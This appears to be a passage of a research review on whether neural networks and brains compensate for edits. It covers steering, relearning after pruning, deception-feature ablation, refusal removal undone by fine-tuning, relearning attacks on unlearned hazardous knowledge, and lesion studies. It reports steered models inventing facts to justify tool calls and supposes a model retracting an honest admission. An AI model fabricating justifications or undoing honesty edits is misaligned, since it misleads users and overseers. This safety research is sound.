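*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used steering to change whether two reasoning models called a tool, such as a search function. Reasoning made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. On one benchmark, at the highest steering strength, it called a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it normally wouldn't have, compared with 29 when the researchers turned off its chain of thought.

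Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or user intentions to justify the call, and in the other 5 it had dismissed a known obstacle. For example, one user asked it to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it decided to set the volume to 100. Its reasoning included the word "wait", which is usually a sign of self-correction, but here it led toward the steered decision.

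The models sometimes kept their original decision despite the steering, and in some of those cases they reasoned for much longer. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B away from calling a tool and it called one anyway, its reasoning grew from an average of 208 tokens to 477. The extra reasoning may have contributed to this outcome. But reasoning also grew longer when the steering succeeded, so length alone doesn't show that the model was counteracting the steering.

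The timing of the edit also seems to matter. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that reasoning a model wrote before an edit counteracted the edit, whereas reasoning it wrote while the edit was active was consistent with it.

Steering can also target self-correction. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3 reasoning models away from expressing doubt about their work by adding a vector at the breaks between paragraphs. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, generated 45.8% fewer tokens on school mathematics and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. With the strength tuned for each model, versions with up to 235 billion parameters still generated 30–35% fewer tokens on a harder set of problems. So a model more than three times the size of Llama-3.3-70B did not undo this steering.

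On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size, presumably because steering removed some useful checks. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similarly small loss, with steered models slightly less able to recover from wrong answers. An edit that suppresses doubt might therefore also make a model less able to recover from another edit, though neither paper tests this.

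Vitenko's results also show that a measure based on particular phrases can easily miss self-correction. Under full-strength steering, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers to hard problems, and a count of English words like "wait" misses checks written in Chinese. In one example, the model kept checking its work without using any of the counted words.

### Steering that leaves no visible error

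McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering toward or away from harmful or dishonest behavior, so their 3.8% is not an estimate of how often a model would overcome an edit meant to suppress lying. They also chose concrete, irrelevant topics because these are easier to recognize, as when a question about probability gets an answer about body positions. An edit that makes a model more honest would ideally produce a fluent answer to the right question, with no off-topic text for the model to correct.

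An honest answer could still conflict with another part of the model's input. Suppose a company instructs a model to hide a product defect, and steering makes it admit the defect to a customer. The admission breaks the instruction, so the model might then retract the admission and say it had misspoken. A test for this would need to score the whole conversation, since a test that stopped at the first honest sentence would count the edit as a success.

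## Relearning when training continues after an edit

Self-repair uses connections a network already has, but training can build new ones. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss (the model's error on the training examples) and adjusts the weights to lower it. If an edit removes something the model needs for those examples, the loss rises, and weights that had been stable start to change.

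Suppose a model's output is (a + b)x, where a and b are weights, and the correct output is x. Earlier training has left a = 1 and b = 0. With the loss ½(output − x)², the gradient for b is (a + b − 1)x², which is zero, so b stays at 0. If an edit then holds a at 0 and training continues with x = 1, the gradient starts at −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, b rises to 0.1 after one step and 0.19 after two, and passes 0.9 after 22. The output has almost recovered by then, though a is still 0. But if x is 0 in every new training example, the gradient is zero and b stays at 0.

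A removed function returns if it still lowers the loss on the new examples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gradient routing signal around a constraint wherever the loss keeps falling. To attribute a recovery to the edit, an experimenter also has to train an unedited copy the same way, because the training might strengthen the behavior even without the edit.

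### Relearning after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) gave an early demonstration of relearning in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters. They trained it to find the names of people, places and organizations in text, then ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to location names and to other words. They pruned the top half by setting the neurons' weights to zero, then retrained the model on the same task.

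They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the pruning, then rose to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining (two passes through the training data) and to 0.928 after eight.

More of the neurons most closely tied to location names were now in earlier layers. The last layer's share fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%. Neurons that came to represent the concept tended to have responded to something similar before. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also began responding to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Lo and colleagues treat this link between earlier and later responses as tentative. The shift between layers also calls for some caution, because their measure ranks neurons against each other, so some surviving neurons must rank high whatever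 the pruning removes.

The pruning reduced F1 by 95% for location names and by 96% for all names, so it wasn't specific to locations. The experiment therefore tests recovery from severe general damage more than the return of one deleted concept.

A random-pruning control should help here, but they ran it only on another small model, DistilGPT2:

| DistilGPT2, F1 on all names | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
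|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept neurons pruned | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| Random neurons pruned | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Random pruning did more damage than removing the neurons ranked most important for the concept. Lo and colleagues say this fits their expectations, but if the ranking had found the neurons the task depends on, we would expect removing them to do more damage than random pruning. They also conclude that rapid recovery is specific to concept pruning, but the concept-pruned model had only 0.049 to regain, and the randomly pruned model gained more in the first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069).

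Both models also ended above their original scores, so the original training had probably stopped too early. An unpruned DistilGPT2 might have improved just as much with eight more epochs. The DistilBERT result still shows that a network can relearn a task within two epochs of losing half its neurons, when training continues on exactly that task.

### Cyclic ablation

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, applied the same idea to deception in DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. Deception here meant giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for one. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, and Kapelko trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP activations in layers 2 and 3. Each SAE feature f received a "deception score":

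score(f) = highest activation of f on the false statements / average activation of f on the true statements

In each cycle, Kapelko removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, limiting the number to keep perplexity from rising too far. Kapelko then fine-tuned the model for five epochs on the false statements alone and measured the score again before starting the next cycle.

Over ten cycles, the score dropped after every removal and recovered during every round of fine-tuning, often to a higher level than before. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5, mostly during the fine-tuning. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its general language ability.

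The experiment can't support that conclusion, mainly because the fine-tuning trained the model to recover. Every example rewarded it for producing false statements, so features that respond to false statements would probably have grown stronger in an unedited model too. Kapelko also didn't ablate random features for comparison, as the paper acknowledges. The ablation may not have caused the rise in perplexity either, since fifty epochs on 1,000 false statements could easily damage such a small model on their own.

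The score is a poor measure of deception. It compares a maximum with an average, so a feature can score high without distinguishing true from false. For example, a feature whose activation averages 0.5 and peaks at 5 on both sets scores 10. The score also doesn't count false answers, and part of the drop after each ablation occurs because Kapelko set the activations of previously removed features to zero when calculating it.

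The experiment does show that further training can make a list of features out of date. Kapelko first tried to block the same features in every cycle, and perplexity reached 120 after one round of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had changed the model's activations so much that the old SAE no longer described them. A developer who edits a model through SAE latents would therefore need to check, and perhaps retrain, the SAE after each model update.

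### Ordinary fine-tuning after an edit

Glass and colleagues provide better evidence because their training data weren't chosen to undo the edit and they also trained unedited copies. They removed the direction for refusing harmful requests, then trained copies of each edited model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used example answers from a general instruction dataset, about 0.1% of which were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used a reward model that scored the model's own answers.

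| Share of harmful requests refused | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, SFT undid 69% of the edit's effect and RLHF undid 2%. The same SFT raised refusals only from 90% to 94% in the unedited models, so the large rise in the edited models was mostly a response to what the edit had removed. SFT undid only 27% on average of the effect of an edit that made answers shorter, and the training data contained little that opposed that edit.

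RLHF also gave low rewards for complying with harmful requests, but refusals still didn't return, probably because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model produces, and the edited models hardly ever refused. The two methods used different data and settings, though, so the table doesn't show that RLHF is generally less likely to undo an edit.

After SFT, the layers regained only about 1% of their original strength along the removed direction. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along that direction as along random ones, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the original. Glass and colleagues didn't trace what restored the refusals, so training could have formed new connections or strengthened existing circuits. They suspect that removing the same direction again wouldn't suppress refusal.

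Here the edit removed a safety behavior, but continued training could also bring back an unwanted behavior that an edit had suppressed. A developer who suppresses deception and then fine-tunes the model on customer conversations would need to know whether even a small fraction of those conversations reinforce misleading answers.

### Preventative steering

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues deliberately used a model's tendency to adapt to an edit during training. They worked with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy or making things up. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterward.

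Suppose the activation along the trait's direction is w + ε, where w comes from the weights and ε is the amount the developer adds with a steering vector. A total of 3 fits the training data best, and w starts at 0. Without steering, training raises w to 3, and the model acquires the trait. With ε = 3, the total is already 3, so w stays at 0. With ε = 5, training lowers w to −2, so once the developer removes the vector, the model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

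Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found this pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately evil answers, such as advice on manipulating people. Without steering, the model's activations moved 5.7 units along the "evil" direction. With steering during training, they ended 7.0 units below the original model's along that direction after the vector was removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's evil score after training was 92 without steering, 33 at a steering strength of 2 and 3 at a strength of 9. A random vector of the same length as the strength-2 vector left 98% of the trait in place.

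The one-number example does not fully explain these results. Before training, the vector lowered the loss most at a strength of 0.75, which suggests that a shift of about this size best fit the data. If only the size of this shift mattered, a strength of 1 should have prevented the trait, but the trait score was still 63. Grant and colleagues also removed the part of the gradient along the evil direction while steering, which weakened the protection but did not eliminate it. Preventative steering must therefore also change what the model learns in other directions.

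Steering can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. When the evil answers were all in capital letters, the unsteered model wrote 99% of its letters as capitals, and the model steered at strength 2 wrote 51%. At strength 3 or more, steering mostly prevented the model from learning to write in capitals.

Adding the vector during training (preventative steering) usually harms the model's performance less than subtracting it afterward, at run time. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught a model 1,000 recent facts, which also made it more willing to invent answers. Both methods could bring the rate of invented answers back to its original level. At that level, the model got 79% of the new facts right with preventative steering and 37% with run-time steering, compared with 93% without steering.

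Steering worked less well in other tests on the same trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on answers full of invented claims. Even at the highest steering strength, the trait score stayed between 70 and 95 out of 100. Grant and colleagues also reduced this trait only slightly, from 99 to 86. Chen and Arditi had trained on true facts and steered every layer, while the other two teams trained on examples of the trait and steered one layer. Either difference could explain the weaker results.

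Tang and colleagues also found side effects that tests of general knowledge didn't detect. In one Qwen model, steering against invented claims cut compliance with one set of harmful requests from 72% to 4%. Fine-tuning had itself weakened refusals, and much of the drop may have come from steering preventing that. Steering against sycophancy in a larger Qwen model raised compliance with another set from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

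Preventative steering protects a model only during the training in which it is used. If someone later trains the model on similar data without the vector, fitting the data will again require a value of 3, and w will rise to that value.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) projects the unwanted direction out of the activations during training, so the model can't use it to fit the data. If g is the gradient arriving at the projection and d is the unit vector along the removed direction, the gradient passed back to earlier layers is g − d(dᵀg), which has no component along d. The loss therefore doesn't train earlier layers to write along d.

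The training data still contain the unwanted trait, though, so the model can learn it in another way. Grant and colleagues trained a model on the evil answers without steering, removing the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer. The model's evil score was 89.6, almost the same as the 90.0 it reached with the full gradient. Blocking one direction in the gradient was therefore not enough to prevent the trait, though CAFT may do better because it also removes the direction from the activations.

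Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared CAFT with preventative steering in nine training setups, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. On average, CAFT gave a worse balance between the two traits than preventative steering, which in turn gave a worse balance than the researchers' own method. Their method trains a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, attaches them during the main training and then discards them. Results varied a lot between setups, and the confidence intervals were wide.

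A smaller experiment was more favorable to ablation during training. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), setting four SAE features to zero while a model ran left an unwanted behavior at 88%, but fine-tuning with the same features held at zero reduced it to 0%. The paper attributes the first result to other circuits compensating, although it would be explained equally well if the behavior also depended on features outside those four. The second result supports CAFT only if fine-tuning on the same data without ablation would not have removed the behavior.

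### Unlearning and relearning attacks

Unlearning researchers, who train models to lose a capability, have studied relearning in the most detail. They worry that someone could download a model and fine-tune it to recover dangerous knowledge. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), resembles a permanent activation edit because it trains the weights to push activations on dangerous topics toward a random vector.

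Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned such models on hazardous biology and counted the training steps until they answered 60% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. Other methods they tested include negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model against the unwanted text, and TAR, which simulates relearning attacks during training. They stopped after 510 steps:

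| Model | Starting accuracy | Steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | not reached (56%) | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | not reached (51%) | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | not reached (31%) | 66 | 66 |
| Hazardous text filtered from pretraining | 41% | not tested | not reached (48%) | 126 |

TAR looks almost impossible to undo at the lowest learning rate, but 66 steps are enough at a rate ten times higher. A claim that unlearning resists retraining is therefore poorly supported unless it has been tested across a range of learning rates. The step counts include some new learning as well as recovery, because the 60% target is higher than the original model's accuracy.

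Fine-tuning can restore a removed capability even when the training data is unrelated to it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. According to the survey, NPO leaves a model in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small change to the weights undoes the unlearning. Newer methods try to widen that valley.

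Some newer methods reportedly resist relearning much better. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), three epochs of relearning raised an NPO model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 26% to 51%, while a model trained with the paper's own method stayed at 26%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that its method leads to lower accuracy after an attack, even compared with models that had forgotten just as much beforehand. Rosati and colleagues' results depend strongly on the learning rate, so both methods would need to be tested against the same range of attacks before anyone could call them durable.

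Rosati and colleagues tried to make training fail. If a model computes pqx, with p = 10,000 and q = 1/10,000, the output is x, but a small change to q has 10,000 times the effect it would have if p were 1. With a squared-error loss and x = 1, gradient descent on q overshoots unless the learning rate is below 0.00000002. In a real model, the researchers enlarged parts of a few weight matrices and added layers that cancel the change. When the enlargement was big enough, fine-tuning broke the model at every learning rate they tried. But an attacker who knows about the method can multiply p and q back together, and the researchers prove that a broad class of such defenses has a similar weakness. The method also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

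### Removing a capability during pretraining

In Rosati and colleagues' test, the filtered model resisted relearning longest, presumably because it had learned less of the material to begin with. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical 20% of the training text. Every 50 training steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

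They then measured how much medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, a filtered model with RMU added afterward needed 0.15 million, and the model with suppression needed 2.09 million. The advantage over filtering alone grew with size, from about 3 times in the smallest model (113 million parameters) to 20 times in the largest, with little loss of general ability. Suppression slowed relearning but didn't prevent it, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

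A different approach, gradient routing, lets the model learn the capability, but only in a part that developers can delete. For example, training on virology text updates only the weights of a designated module. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that deleting such a module leaves a model with nearly the same capabilities as one trained with that data filtered out. Deleting the module is still ablation, but the rest of the network has had little chance to learn the capability, so it has less to rebuild it from.

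Both approaches depend on labeling the training text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Routing can tolerate some missed documents, because what the model learns from them still tends to end up partly in the designated weights. Deception would be harder to isolate than virology, since examples of people misleading each other appear throughout fiction, news and ordinary conversation.

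## Lesions, temporary silencing and recovery in brains

The connections in a living brain keep changing even while an experimenter disables part of it, so neuroscientists have worried about compensation much longer than AI researchers have.

Neuroscientists disable brain areas in two main ways. A lesion destroys the tissue permanently, while acute inactivation silences it temporarily. Muscimol, a drug commonly used for acute inactivation, mimics one of the brain's inhibitory signals and wears off after a few hours. Optogenetics is much faster. Researchers make neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch them off or on.

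Lesions and temporary silencing often give different results, and silencing nearly always disrupts behavior more. Experiments on rats and songbirds have shown that the silencing result can be the misleading one. The usual explanation for the difference, that the brain has time to compensate after a lesion, would instead make silencing the better measure of what an area does.

### Skills that survive a lesion but not an injection

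In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat solves this task with its own sequence of paw movements, which it repeats very precisely. The same laboratory had already found that rats still had this skill when first tested, 5 to 10 days after a lesion destroyed their motor cortex.

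By contrast, injecting muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats sharply reduced their performance and disordered their paw movements, even though the drug reached a much smaller volume than the lesions had destroyed. Two of the rats later received larger injections and earned no rewards. Another comparison comes from one rat that had performed badly after even the weakest dose of muscimol. The researchers later destroyed its motor cortex, and ten days after the lesion it performed as well as before.

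The researchers also used light to stimulate motor cortex in five other rats, for either 50 milliseconds or one second, starting at the first lever press. Both durations disrupted the skill, so a sudden increase or decrease in the signals from motor cortex is enough to disrupt it.

In zebra finches, a brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which researchers think generates the timing of the song. In the songbird experiments, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were close to the originals. When five birds received muscimol in Nif instead, they typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into variable, unstructured sounds like the babbling of young birds.

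Birds that have lost HVC also babble, so the drug might have caused the babbling by leaking from Nif into HVC. To check, the researchers injected the same dose above Nif, closer to HVC, and the songs didn't change.

### How an area can fail when its neighbor goes silent

To find out what happened in HVC, the researchers recorded its activity while destroying Nif. Surgery stops birds from singing for a day or two, and the researchers expected the recovery to happen during that time. They therefore implanted the electrodes in advance and later destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current. This worked well enough in 4 of 11 birds.

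HVC's background activity dropped immediately, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, about 63% of the lost activity had returned after 3.4 hours and 95% after ten. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. By the second day, the songs were reliably normal. By the third day, HVC's activity during singing differed from its original pattern by no more than the normal drift in recordings over that time.

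HVC therefore doesn't seem to need information from Nif to produce the song. At first it needs Nif's excitation to keep its neurons close enough to firing, but it can adjust to losing that. The babbling after muscimol was an off-target effect, a deficit caused by disturbing an area that depended on the silenced one. Otchy and colleagues call an area like Nif permissive for a behavior, and reserve "instructive" for an area that supplies information or computation the behavior can't get elsewhere.

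They think the adjustment is homeostatic, meaning that neurons change their own sensitivity to keep their activity near a usual level. A simple rule of this kind is

change in θ = η(r − r*)

where θ is the input a neuron needs before it fires, r is its recent firing rate, r* is its usual rate, and η is a small positive number. Suppose an HVC neuron needs an input of 10 and receives 8 from other HVC neurons and 4 from Nif. It fires, because 12 is more than 10. Without Nif it receives only 8 and goes silent, so r falls below r*, and θ drops until an input of 8 is enough. The rule depends only on the neuron's own activity and contains no measure of whether the song is right.

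Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons excites the next. Removing the input from Nif slowed activity along the chain and often stopped it partway, and lowering the neurons' thresholds restored normal activity. The real birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early after the lesion, then recovered. But the simulation worked about as well when the neurons adjusted the strength of their connections instead of their thresholds, so it doesn't show how the birds recovered.

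The recovery didn't require practice. The rats had no access to the task between the lesion and the test, and the birds that lost Nif on both sides had not sung before their first recorded songs. The birds with one-sided lesions did sing while they recovered, but the pattern of HVC's activity recovered mostly at night, after the day's singing had ended. Its overall strength recovered during the day.

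The evidence is weaker for the rats, because the researchers didn't record from the areas that receive signals from motor cortex. An off-target effect is a reasonable explanation for the rats' deficit, but the researchers observed the downstream area failing and recovering only in the birds.

### Telling recovery from replacement

Not every deficit that fades is an off-target effect. A rough equation separates the possibilities:

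measured deficit = the area's own contribution + off-target damage − compensation

Suppose silencing an area lowers an animal's performance by 6 points and the animal then recovers completely. The scores would be the same whether the area contributed nothing and the drop came from off-target damage that later healed, or the area contributed all 6 points and another area later learned to supply them.

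Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, found a way to separate them by bringing the silenced area back and then silencing it again. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to suppress the primary visual cortex (V1). The experiment had three stages:

- In the first stage they silenced V1 on a third of the trials, and the mice did much worse on those trials.
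- In the second they silenced V1 throughout each daily session for six days. By the first full day, the mice's detection threshold was no longer significantly different from normal.
- In the third they returned to silencing V1 on a third of the trials, and the deficit came back within a day.

Silencing V1 again brought the deficit back, which suggests that mice normally rely on V1, can use another circuit when V1 is unavailable, and go back to V1 when they can. If the mice had recovered because a downstream area no longer needed V1's excitation, silencing V1 again should have had little effect.

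If a homeostatic adjustment had worn off before the third stage, it should also have worn off overnight during the second stage, because V1 was active between the daily sessions too. The mice would then have started each session badly, but they didn't. The sessions also lasted only about an hour, while HVC needed hours to recover.

The light reduced V1's activity by about three-quarters. In *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) point out that downstream areas may treat such leftover activity as normal input even if it is uninformative. In Quintana's experiment, mice might have learned to respond to weaker signals from V1 when every trial was silenced, and stopped doing so when most trials were normal. Leftover activity can't explain all of the recovery, though. Mice whose V1 the researchers had destroyed also recovered most of their ability within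 about a week, so some other circuit must have been enough for them.

### Removing both pathways for eye movements

Researchers can also identify a replacement by removing it along with the original area. In monkeys, the frontal eye field, at the front of the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can each drive the brainstem circuits for eye movement. Schiller, True and Conway (1979), in *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements*, found that losing either area caused only subtle deficits, while losing both abolished control of saccades, the quick eye movements from one target to another.

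One test used a board with pieces of apple in slots. According to MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements*, monkeys that had lost one of the two areas on both sides of the brain still looked at the pieces as they picked them out. Monkeys that had lost both areas kept taking and eating the apple but could no longer direct their eyes at it. This deficit lasted, and *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex* describes little recovery over time.

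The remaining area doesn't take over immediately. *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model of the superior colliculus* cites an experiment in which large muscimol injections into both colliculi left a monkey unable to make any saccades toward visual targets. After a permanent lesion of the same area, accurate movements return, though they are slower and start later. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe an experiment in which researchers silenced the colliculus and then electrically stimulated the frontal eye field. In about half the cases, this produced no eye movement.

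This delay makes simple redundancy unlikely. If the frontal eye field could already produce normal eye movements alone, silencing the colliculus would have had no effect even at first. During the recovery, the frontal eye field may have started to contribute more, or the brainstem may have readjusted after losing its usual input from the colliculus. The double lesion shows that the recovered movements depend on the remaining area, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

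How complete the recovery looks also depends on the test. Schiller and Chou (1998), in *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, gave monkeys harder tasks, with several targets that appeared at slightly different times. On these tasks, losing the frontal eye field alone produced large, lasting deficits that had not shown up on simpler tests.

Double lesions can also mislead, because removing more tissue makes unintended damage more likely. Bell and Bultitude recount a case in which monkeys had only mild trouble recognizing objects after losing either the amygdala or the hippocampus, but serious trouble after losing both. Damage to nearby cortex, which surgeons had to cut through to reach these areas, made it look as if each area could stand in for the other. When researchers later destroyed both areas with a toxin that spared this cortex, the monkeys had no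 deficit.

The same objection applies to removing many components from a language model at once. Gong and colleagues addressed it for the name movers in GPT-2 small with a control in which they removed other sets of heads, causing similar damage. Researchers who remove a component together with its suspected backups need a control of this kind.

### Compensation within minutes

Brains can also compensate while an area is still silenced, and much faster than a bird recovers its song. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced an area called LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys. Two of the monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four answered by looking left or right.

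At first, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced LIP less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they got about 60% of trials right when the correct answer was on that side and 80–100% when it was on the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, though LIP remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next.

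The compensation was specific to the task that the monkeys had been doing, unlike the songbirds' recovery, which happened without practice. It doesn't look like a general readjustment of the brain's activity, because when the researchers offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides at once at the end of a session, both still strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side.

The result may also explain why two earlier teams found little or no effect from silencing LIP. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as those teams did and analyzed the first hundred trials separately. An average over a whole session could easily have hidden the effect. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that an area may play a causal role in a behavior even if silencing it appears to do nothing.

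Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, found compensation on an even shorter timescale. They used light to suppress small groups of neurons in MT, an area that responds to motion, while two monkeys judged whether dots were moving left or right. They measured the resulting bias by the percentage of dots that would have to move in one direction to cancel it:

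| Trials compared | Size of the bias |
|---|---|
| First 500 trials of a session | 3.5% |
| Later trials | 0.7% |
| Short displays, early in a session | 4.7% |
| Displays longer than about 350 milliseconds, early in a session | 0.6% |

The neurons hadn't recovered. In the long sessions in the first two rows, the light suppressed them somewhat more in the later trials. Reward doesn't explain the change well either, since the monkeys earned slightly more on trials with the light on than with it off.

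The effect of display length is hard to explain. Short and long displays came in random order, and the light suppressed early activity equally in both, so the monkey couldn't have known in advance which it would get. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that later brain areas come to treat the suppressed signals as unreliable and start using other sources, but only after a few hundred milliseconds. They describe this as speculative. The data are also limited, since most single sessions showed no reliable effect, and display length affected the monkeys' confidence more clearly than their choices.

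In earlier experiments with one of these monkeys, the researchers electrically stimulated the motion-sensitive cortex, and the resulting bias lasted for the whole session. This could mean that it is harder for brains to compensate for added activity than for missing activity. But one experiment used light and the other used electricity, so comparing them doesn't show whether this is true.

In memory experiments, the effect of silencing a brain area can also depend on how long the silencing lasts. In 2011, Goshen and colleagues silenced part of the hippocampus in mice that had learned to fear a place weeks earlier. Silencing it only during the memory test impaired recall, but starting half an hour earlier and continuing through the test did not. Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017), in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, cite this work as an example of how an intervention's duration can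 affect which compensatory mechanisms it triggers. Other brain areas may have started to support the memory during the longer silencing, though an off-target effect that impaired recall and faded within half an hour would produce the same result.

### Why a spare copy isn't always enough

Recovery through a second copy of information is easiest to observe in short-term memory. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) had mice feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait 1.7 seconds, and then lick left or right. During the wait, neurons in the frontal cortex of both hemispheres encode which way the mouse will lick.

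The researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere in mice, then measured how well its neurons distinguished left from right. By the end of the wait, the difference in firing rate between the two choices had recovered to 2.24 spikes per second, compared with 2.87 on undisturbed trials. The mice chose correctly 77.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% on undisturbed trials. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres, the difference in firing rate disappeared and did not return, as expected if each hemisphere normally restores the choice from the other's copy.

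But not every mouse recovered. In some mice, the left hemisphere drove the right, so silencing the left side erased the choice from both. The mice recovered best when each hemisphere could hold the choice while the other was silent. This independence depended partly on training. The left hemisphere tended to dominate in mice that felt the pole with their right whiskers, and dominance shifted to the right hemisphere in mice that used their left.

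A change elsewhere in the brain also doesn't prove compensation. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex after Brain Injury* (2021), Moreau-Debord, Serrano and colleagues silenced the hand area of motor cortex in two monkeys. Half an hour later, neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres had changed their firing in many different ways, even during movements of the unaffected hand. These early changes didn't restore the monkeys' grasping, which was getting worse at the time, and after three hours they couldn't do the task at all with the affected hand.

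Brain scans can show extra activity after an area is silenced, but not whether that activity compensates for the loss. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced the lateral intraparietal area on one side, which made monkeys choose targets on the opposite side less often. When the monkeys did choose those targets, several areas in both hemispheres were more active than usual. These areas may have been compensating, but researchers would have to silence them too to find out.

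Activity that appears after cells are silenced can even replace a behavior rather than restore it. Denny and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues labeled the 6% of cells in one part of a mouse's hippocampus that had been active in a place where it received cocaine. When they silenced these cells, other cells that had been quiet became active, and the mice lost their preference for the place. The newly active cells supported a different memory of the place, so they didn't restore the original behavior as backups would.

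### The dispute over cortical reorganization

Scientists have often described recovery from brain damage as reorganization, in which a piece of cortex takes over a new function. In 2023, Makin and Krakauer argued that in many of the best-known examples, the cortex already had the capacity it seemed to gain. After a monkey loses a finger, for instance, the patch of cortex that had responded to it begins to respond to the neighboring fingers. On their view, the patch had always received weak signals from those fingers, and the loss only made the signals easier to detect.

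The fast cases fit this view well. A brain can't grow new long-range connections in 350 milliseconds, so the monkeys in the MT experiment must have used connections they already had. The mice that lost the use of V1 probably did the same, because they recovered by the next day and went back to relying on V1 just as quickly. In the songbirds, HVC recovered its old function rather than taking on a new one.

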